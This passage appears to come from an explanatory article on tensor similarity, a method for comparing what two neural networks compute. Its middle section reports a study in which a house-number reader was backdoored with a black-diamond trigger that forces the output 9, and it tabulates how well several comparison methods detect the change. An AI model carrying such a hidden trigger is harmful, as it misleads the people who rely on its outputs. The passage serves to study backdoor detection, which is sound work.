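B: x1*x3 + x2*x3 - 2*x1*x2*x3^2
```

The two polynomials agree on bits, but not at x3 = 0.5. The main version of tensor similarity corresponds to comparing outputs on normally distributed inputs, and it gives them a similarity of only 2/√84, or about 0.22. Someone who cares only about the eight rows would have to weight the inputs differently.

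Looking beyond the usual inputs is useful for finding backdoors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond on some images, which they labelled as 9. The network learned to return 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. They measured how clearly each kind of comparison separated versions of the network from before and after the change:

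| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if one already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it works only modestly better than comparing raw weights unless one knows which output to examine. It also requires an earlier version of the network for comparison, and a low similarity shows that the function has changed but not how.

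In an online discussion of *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a reader worried that, for language models, most of the measured difference would come from random strings of text. The reply was that this sensitivity is a feature, and that anyone who cares about particular inputs could weight the comparison by a dataset. For now, the method doesn't apply to most leading language models because they don't use the required architecture.
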